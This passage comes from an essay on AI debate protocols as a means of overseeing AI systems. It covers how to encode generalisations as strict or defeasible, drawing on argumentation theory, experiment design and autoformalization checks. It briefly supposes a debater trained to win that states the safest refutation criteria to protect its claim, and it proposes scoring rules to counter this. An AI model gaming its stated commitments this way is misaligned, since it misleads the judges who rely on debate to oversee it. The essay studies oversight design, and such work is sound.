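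For example, the rule may be that a claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, her answer is wrong only if she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. In that case, Bob has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding an error by checking one of the supporting papers at random. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

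The protocol measures this dependence by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of answers that would reverse the overall result if Alice had got exactly those answers wrong. Each block *B* receives a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, and the sensitivity is the largest possible total:

sensitivity = max Σ *w*(*B*), where the weights of all blocks containing any one answer add up to at most 1

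In the example with two thirds of the papers, the sensitivity is 4, which matches Bob's one-in-four chance. If all *n* sub-claims have to be true, and Alice says they are, the sensitivity is *n*. The protocol limits the sensitivity to ρ. With *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so the debaters have to repeat the procedure many times if ρ is large.

The price records fit this scheme if each sub-claim is that sales fell after a particular price rise. Alice reports 34 sub-claims as true and 6 as false. The aggregator represents how strict the generalisation is.

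| The generalisation is true if sales fell after | Answer to Question 2 | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 40 price rises | No | All 6 contrary cases | 6/6 = 1 |
| at least 36 (90%) | No | 2 of the 6 contrary cases | 6/2 = 3 |
| at least 32 (80%) | Yes | 3 of the 34 supporting cases | 34/3 ≈ 11.3 |
| at least 21 (more than half) | Yes | 14 of the 34 supporting cases | 34/14 ≈ 2.4 |

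The refutation of the universal is very stable, because all six contrary records would have to be wrong to overturn it. The verdict that most price rises reduce sales is also quite stable. With a limit of 4, both verdicts would pass Bob's check, although the first is "no" and the second is "yes". The check would reject only the 80% version, because its verdict is close to the threshold.

The protocol protects against mistakes in the answers to sub-claims, but not against a wrong choice of strictness, because strictness is part of the aggregator, which all parties accept before the debate begins. If the standardiser has chosen the wrong aggregator, the verdict will be about the wrong claim even if every later step is sound.

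The protocol could test strictness if it were made a sub-claim. Alice would add "the speaker meant *all*" to her list, and the aggregator would apply the universal test if this is true and the 80% test if it isn't. If she says it is true, the sensitivity rises from 1 to 2, because an error about the speaker's meaning alone would now reverse the result. Bob would challenge that sub-claim half the time, and a judge could rule on it directly.

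AISI's looser standard, that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs, depends on what counts as small. "All price rises reduce sales" and "normally, price rises reduce sales" make very different claims, and a protocol that gave both the same verdict would fail to reflect that difference. But if the speaker's words fit both readings about equally well, a slight difference in how the standardiser interprets them can decide the debate. In that case, the size of the change in meaning matters less than how little evidence there was for choosing one reading over the other.

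### Varying one word

No published experiment seems to have changed only the strictness of a premise and measured the effect on debate judges. The experiments on ducks and lorches compare similar wordings, but nobody in them argues for either side. In the debate experiments, researchers did not switch a premise between "all" and "normally" while keeping everything else the same.

A suitable experiment would use real questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. For each question, the researchers would prepare one debate with fixed evidence, including at least one contrary case. They would write line 1 in four versions: with "all", with "normally", as a bare generic, and in the speaker's own words. Each judge would see one version, chosen at random. Half of the judges would also see the original text.

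The judges should say separately what will happen in the new case, whether the generalisation is true, and what the speaker meant. A single verdict would not show whether a judge misread line 1 or read it correctly but inferred too much from its failure. Some of the generalisations should be strict, so that judges who treat every generalisation as a default also make mistakes.

If the wording affects judges' forecasts only when the original text is hidden, showing them that text would be an easy remedy. If it affects their forecasts even when they can see the original text, the judges are adopting the standardiser's reading. A second set of debates should give each side a generalisation and make neither, both or only one of them strict. The debates with only one strict generalisation should swap which side gets it.

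The experiment would be feasible. The researchers would need about 170 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct verdicts from 50% to 65% between two versions. Four versions would take around 680 people, compared with the 507 human judgements that Carro and colleagues collected. But testing the effect of the original text with the same precision would roughly double the number of people needed.

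## Rules for choosing an encoding

Until somebody runs that experiment, the designer of a standardiser has to choose a rule for wording generalisations without knowing how strongly the wording affects judges. The simplest rules give every generalisation the same encoding, which at least prevents the standardiser from treating one side's generalisations more strictly than the other's.

### Always strict

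An analyst can make any argument deductively valid by adding premises. Reconstructive deductivism is the policy of always doing so, and the philosopher Leo Groarke is its main defender. According to *Logical Dialectics* (2002), Groarke argued that arguments other philosophers had called irreducibly inductive relied on unstated assumptions. Once he added those assumptions as premises, each conclusion followed strictly.

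This policy turns every disagreement into one about a premise. The judge only has to decide whether the lines are true, which suits recursive debate.

The difficulty is in choosing the premise to add. Suppose the analyst had said only that firm A is about to raise its price, so its sales will fall. Either of these additions would make the argument valid:

- If firm A raises its price, its sales will fall.
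- All price rises reduce sales.

Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, criticises both kinds of addition. The sentence about firm A restates the analyst's inference, and a judge who can assess it could have assessed the inference directly. The sentence about all price rises gives the opponent something new to test, but only because it claims far more than the analyst did. Govier doubts that this is fair even to a bad argument. For example, Garrett Hardin's argument about population control looks to her like an outright fallacy, but she still hesitates to attribute to him sweeping premises that are easier to attack than what he wrote.

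Refuting the added premise may also prove little, because there is no limit to the sets of premises that would make the argument valid. Firm B is a counterexample to "all price rises reduce sales", but not to "all price rises reduce sales if no rival closes", because its main rival had just closed. The textbook author Stephen Thomas recommends calling an argument unsound if every reasonable way of completing it requires a false premise. Govier objects that nobody could be confident of having considered every way. Careful completions also become very long. She estimates that two simple steps from a history of science would need seven or more extra premises.

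Godden (2003), in *Reconstruction and Representation*, points out that deduction is the strictest of several standards of evidence. A speaker may accept a conclusion if the only counterexamples are very improbable, or if nobody has found one yet. Our analyst, who cites 34 successes and knows about six failures, is clearly aiming at one of these lower standards. A standardiser who applies the deductive standard here attributes a stronger position to the analyst than the analyst holds. In a later paper, *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, Godden accepts deductive reconstruction if the speaker is aiming at the deductive standard or ought to be. A manufacturer who says that a lift's doors cannot open between floors ought to meet that standard, and a single lift whose doors did so would fairly refute the claim.

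Deductivists can reply that they don't have to write "all". They can qualify the added premise, for example by limiting it to normal conditions and stating separately that conditions at firm A are normal. This largely removes the unfairness, although Prakken's objection to turning such premises round still applies.

"Probably" is a less reliable qualifier, because the conclusion of a long argument may not be probable even if every line is. In Godden's hypothetical example, people born in Scotland are more likely than not to have red hair, and people with red hair are more likely than not to have green eyes. It doesn't follow that people born in Scotland are more likely than not to have green eyes, because red-haired Scots may be the exceptions among red-haired people.

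People are still tempted to use the unqualified version in practice. In a later note to *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, Govier says she now finds deductivism more common in application than as a professed theory, and that people still use it to settle questions about missing premises. GAAR adds a premise to get inconclusive arguments past its validity check, and Govier considers premises of this kind redundant. The added premise avoids attributing an unwanted "all" to the speaker, but the judge still has to assess the original inference, which now appears as a premise.

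In his commentary on Godden's paper, Erik Krabbe wonders whether deductivism could be a good strategy for finding the issues two sides need to discuss, but a poor one when somebody needs a fast decision on the conclusion. This distinction seems sensible for debate. Debaters could use strict reconstructions to find where they disagree, as long as nobody gives the judge one as a record of what the analyst said.

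### Always defeasible

A designer could instead make every generalisation a default. Prakken quotes John Pollock's view that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps. We trust our eyes although they sometimes mislead us, and we assume things stay as we last saw them, at least for a while. If Pollock is right, a standardiser that always writes "normally" will seldom misrepresent an everyday argument.

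The philosopher Douglas Walton provided a format for this. He catalogued common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and gave each a list of critical questions that an opponent can ask. His scheme for arguing from cause to effect runs roughly as follows:

1. Generally, if X happens, Y will happen.
2. X has happened or is about to happen.
3. So, presumably, Y will happen.

The scheme's critical questions are how strong the generalisation is, whether the evidence for it is good enough, and whether something else could interfere in this case. A standardiser using the scheme does not have to choose between "all" and "normally", because the template already contains "generally". Prakken notes that defeasible rules in ASPIC+ can represent such schemes. If the opponent answers the question about interference by showing that firm A sells insulin, this undercuts the rule.

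Walton's questions about strength and evidence let an opponent attack a weak generalisation that might be too hard to refute as a bare default rule. Suppose 40 shops repainted their fronts, sales then fell at 22 of them, and somebody argues that repainting generally reduces sales. A bare default rule would support a forecast about the next shop and treat the other 18 shops as exceptions. With Walton's questions, the opponent can object that 55% is too low a rate to justify "generally", and that sales may have fallen at just as many shops that did not repaint.

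The questions let an opponent raise Question 2 again, which nobody can do with a Reiter default. But they set no threshold for strength, so the standardiser should print the count, such as 34 out of 40, next to the generalisation. The rules of the debate must also specify whether an opponent can shift the burden of proof just by asking a question or needs evidence.

Encoding mathematical claims and definitions as defaults is a more serious problem. If "primes are odd" is a default, the number 2 is only an exception and does not refute the false claim. If "multiples of ten are even" is a default, a mistaken report of an odd multiple of ten could defeat a true claim.

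Li and Parsons (2015), in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*, show that strict rules can keep their force without remaining strict. They convert every strict rule in an ASPIC+ knowledge base into a defeasible rule and every axiom into an ordinary premise. Under three conditions, the new system accepts the same conclusions as the old one:

- The original was in good order, with transposed versions of all its strict rules and no contradictions among its strict parts.
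- The converted rules and axioms rank above all the others.
- An argument is only as strong as its weakest rule or premise.

The new system allows extra attacks because anyone may now rebut any conclusion. Li and Parsons prove that these attacks don't change the outcome. An attack on a former axiom fails unless the attacking argument also consists entirely of top-ranked parts, in which case the original system was already inconsistent. When an attack targets the conclusion of a former strict rule, the transposed rules already allowed an attack on an earlier, defeasible step in the same argument. Li and Parsons also see a practical advantage, since ASPIC+'s ban on rebutting strict conclusions is hard to explain to users.

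The rule "multiples of ten are even" can be defeasible in form and still overrule a mistaken report, because it has the highest rank. But somebody has to decide which rules get that rank, and that is the choice between strict and default again. If a standardiser changes "all price rises reduce sales" from a strict rule to a top-ranked default, the rule still overrules the finance director's report that firm B's sales held steady.

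The conversion also gives each former strict rule a name, so debaters can undercut it. Undercutting works regardless of rank, so a debater could suspend a piece of arithmetic by adding an argument that the rule about multiples of ten doesn't apply today. The equivalence holds only for the converted system as it stands, before debaters add such arguments.

For arguments about business, medicine or policy, treating every generalisation as defeasible is a much better starting point than treating every one as strict, provided that the standardiser prints the supporting figures and handles mathematics and definitions separately. This rule will sometimes misrepresent a speaker who meant "all".

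### Ask the arguer

The speaker is the obvious person to consult. Godden quotes the philosopher Mark Vorobej's complaint that accounts of critical thinking treat authors as the best authority on their premises and conclusions, but leave out how strongly authors think the premises support the conclusions.

In a debate, each side could state what would refute its generalisation before it sees the other side's evidence. The analyst's answer would determine the encoding:

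- "One firm that raised its price and kept its sales" means a universal.
- "One such firm where nothing else had changed" means the comparative reading.
- "A record of sales falling after fewer than 80% of price rises" means a threshold.

The opponent would have to answer the same question about the claim that firms keep their sales when a rival closes. This makes it harder for two sides with equally good evidence to end up with one strict line and one lenient one. The timing is an imperfect safeguard, because an analyst who compiled the records already knows about firm B, but the analyst would still have to choose a reading before learning which line the opponent will attack.

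Some deductivists object that an analyst of arguments should study what speakers are committed to, not what they intend. Godden accepts that speakers are committed to having given good reasons. But what counts as a good reason depends on the standard of evidence, and we need facts about the speaker to know which standard applies.

A debater trained to win will give whichever answer helps most, and the safest answer is one under which almost nothing could refute the claim. The analyst might say that only a record of sales falling after fewer than half of price rises would refute it. The judge can counter this by letting the answer limit what the generalisation supports. Line 1 would then mean only that at least half of price rises reduce sales, and the forecast for A would be little more reliable than a coin toss.

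A scoring rule can make this trade-off exact. Suppose the analyst has to state a rate *p*, and pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² for each new price rise that reduces sales and *p*² for each one that doesn't. If the true rate is 85%, the average penalty is:

0.85(1 − *p*)² + 0.15*p*²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.1275, when the analyst states 85%. It rises to 0.15 if the analyst states 100% and to 0.25 if the analyst states 50%. Weather forecasters have long used a score of this kind, the Brier score. It works only for questions whose answers eventually become known, so developers could use it to train debaters, but not in a debate about something nobody can check.

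The analyst cannot ask about a generalisation from a published report if its author is unavailable. Pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion aimed at resolving a difference of opinion, has a procedure for absent parties. According to *Logic In The Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (2010), it covers arguments that the author can reasonably be taken to have meant as valid. The analyst adds the most informative premise that makes the argument valid and is consistent with what the author has said.

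If the report mentions the six failures, consistency rules out "all price rises reduce sales". If it mentions only the 34 successes, the requirement that the premise be informative favours "all", which could be quite unfair to the author. The paper also argues that this procedure is incompatible with the theory's own use of argumentation schemes, so a designer cannot simply combine it with Walton's templates.

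In a debate, it may be enough to question the debater who cites the report. They can state what would refute the version of the generalisation they are relying on, whatever the author meant. If their argument depends on "all" but the report supports only "normally", they have to find other evidence for "all".

Govier also mentions a more radical proposal by Dan Levi, who argued in 1995 that missing premises are a problem only because analysts insist on a premise-and-conclusion format. Without that format, the context and the speaker's voice would help readers interpret the argument. A standardiser can keep some of this help by printing the author's original sentence next to line 1.

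### Run both

If nobody can say what a generalisation meant, a standardiser could encode it as both strict and defeasible and report whether the verdict changes. In the price debate the verdict changes, because the opponent wins with "all" and the analyst wins with "normally". The judge would then know that the outcome depends on one word, and could check the analyst's original sentence, which says "other things being equal". If firm A's board had cancelled the price rise, the argument would fail under both encodings, so nobody would need to settle what the analyst meant.

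No published system seems to do this, but some come fairly close. Brunello and colleagues survey methods in which a model writes several formulas for the same sentence. Some of these take a majority vote, which reduces grammatical errors. A vote could do harm with the price sentence, though. If six out of ten drafts were universals, the vote would discard the default reading, and the judge would not know that four drafts had disagreed.

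Another system in the survey, by Hyun Ryu and others, compares drafts in pairs. If two formulas are not equivalent, a solver constructs a case in which one is true and the other false, and a language model uses that case to choose between them. Suppose one draft of the price sentence is a plain universal and the other has McCarthy's abnormality predicate. The solver's case would then be firm B, an abnormal firm that raised its price and kept its sales. This would be a good case to put to the analyst, but the system gives it to the model instead.

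Each generalisation that could be either strict or defeasible doubles the number of versions of the argument to check, so ten of them give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. A designer can avoid most of this work by changing only one or two encodings at a time.

| Method | Runs for ten generalisations | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one at a time | 1 + 10 = 11 | Effects that need two or more changes together |
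| Change one or two at a time | 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 | Effects that need three or more changes together |
| Try every combination | 1,024 | Nothing, if there are only two possible encodings |

Such joint effects are easy to produce. Suppose the analyst also argues that A's product sells badly in winter, which is about to begin. Suppose this generalisation has known contrary cases too. With both generalisations as defaults, each supports the forecast. If only the price line becomes a universal, B refutes it, but the winter argument still supports the forecast. If only the winter line becomes a universal, the price argument still supports the forecast. The forecast loses its support only if both lines become universals, so anyone relying on the 11 runs would wrongly conclude that the wording doesn't matter.

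A second set of runs, starting with everything strict, would reveal the problem, because changing either line to a default would then restore the forecast. Both sets together take 22 runs, which seems worthwhile, though they can still miss more complicated combinations.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a solver compared formulas translated from Texas traffic and wildlife law, and every comparison took less than a second. At that speed, 1,024 runs would take at most about 17 minutes.

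People are much slower than a program. If a judge needed 20 minutes per version, 11 versions would take nearly four hours and 1,024 would take over 340. Each version would also need a new judge, since nobody can forget the earlier ones. So a program has to do the runs and give the judge a summary. Excluding readings that the speaker's wording has already ruled out reduces the number of runs. If only three of the ten generalisations are in doubt, eight runs cover every combination. But if all five readings of the price sentence were possible for each of the ten generalisations, there would be nearly ten million combinations.

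Running an argument under both the strict and the defeasible encoding works best for finding the one or two lines worth asking the speaker about. It cannot determine which encoding is right. If the verdict changes, a judge who has to name a winner still needs another rule, and a debater with a weak case may try to make every generalisation look doubtful.

### Flag doubt

A standardiser could also mark the lines it is unsure about. In their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues had models judge formulas as "yes", "no" or "?". A model that answered "?" had to label the problem as ambiguity, uncertainty or something else. If the sentence was ambiguous, it also had to write a formula for another reading. For the price sentence, this procedure would ideally produce both a universal and a default.

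The three verdicts helped predict whether the final formula was correct. Models kept the formulas they marked "yes" and rewrote the others. Averaged over three models and three collections, the final formula was correct in 93% of the "yes" cases, 51% of the "no" cases and 28% of the "?" cases. Models rarely marked correct formulas as wrong. On FOLIO, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, did so for about 3% of them.

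These figures don't show that the verdicts would reveal a change of strictness, because the auditors themselves read general rules as universals. A designer who wants such changes flagged should add an abnormality predicate to the vocabulary and use the prompt to ask directly whether one contrary case would refute the sentence as the speaker meant it.

Back-translation is a different kind of check, which turns a formula into English and then back into a formula. Amrollahi and colleagues applied it to their legal rules. If the two formulas weren't equivalent, a model made up to three attempts to find and repair the faulty step.

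Before repairs, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude Opus 4.6 handled every step, repairs raised the figure to about 85% in both areas. When GPT-5.2 did the translations and repairs and Claude only located the errors, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

The check detects changes in meaning between one translation and the next. The recurring failures that no repair method fixed included clauses that suspend a duty under some condition. The model restated the exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. So if a model keeps "except on necessities" in the first formula but garbles it when translating back, the solver will detect the difference.

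Amrollahi and colleagues warn that comparing two formulas will not detect an exception that was lost at the start, because the formulas then agree even though both are wrong.

They also used a smaller language model to compare the original English with the back-translation. This comparison is more likely to catch a change of strictness, because it included a category, "Strengthened", for back-translations that claim more than the original. For example, "All price rises reduce sales" claims more than "Price rises normally reduce sales".

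Faithful back-translations often ended up in that category too, because they were wordier than the original and so looked stricter. The researchers therefore left the category out of their measure of drift, which counted only contradictory or unrelated meanings. Even by this narrower measure, about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test had drifted.

A person may do better than either automatic check. When the program translates a universal back into English, it could add "without exception" and show the result to the side that made the argument. An analyst who reads "every firm that raises its price loses sales, without exception" would probably object at once, even without knowing what the symbol ∀ means. For a default, the program could write "firms that raise their prices normally lose sales, and firm B alone does not refute this" and show it to the opponent, who has the best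 reason to object if the analyst said "all".
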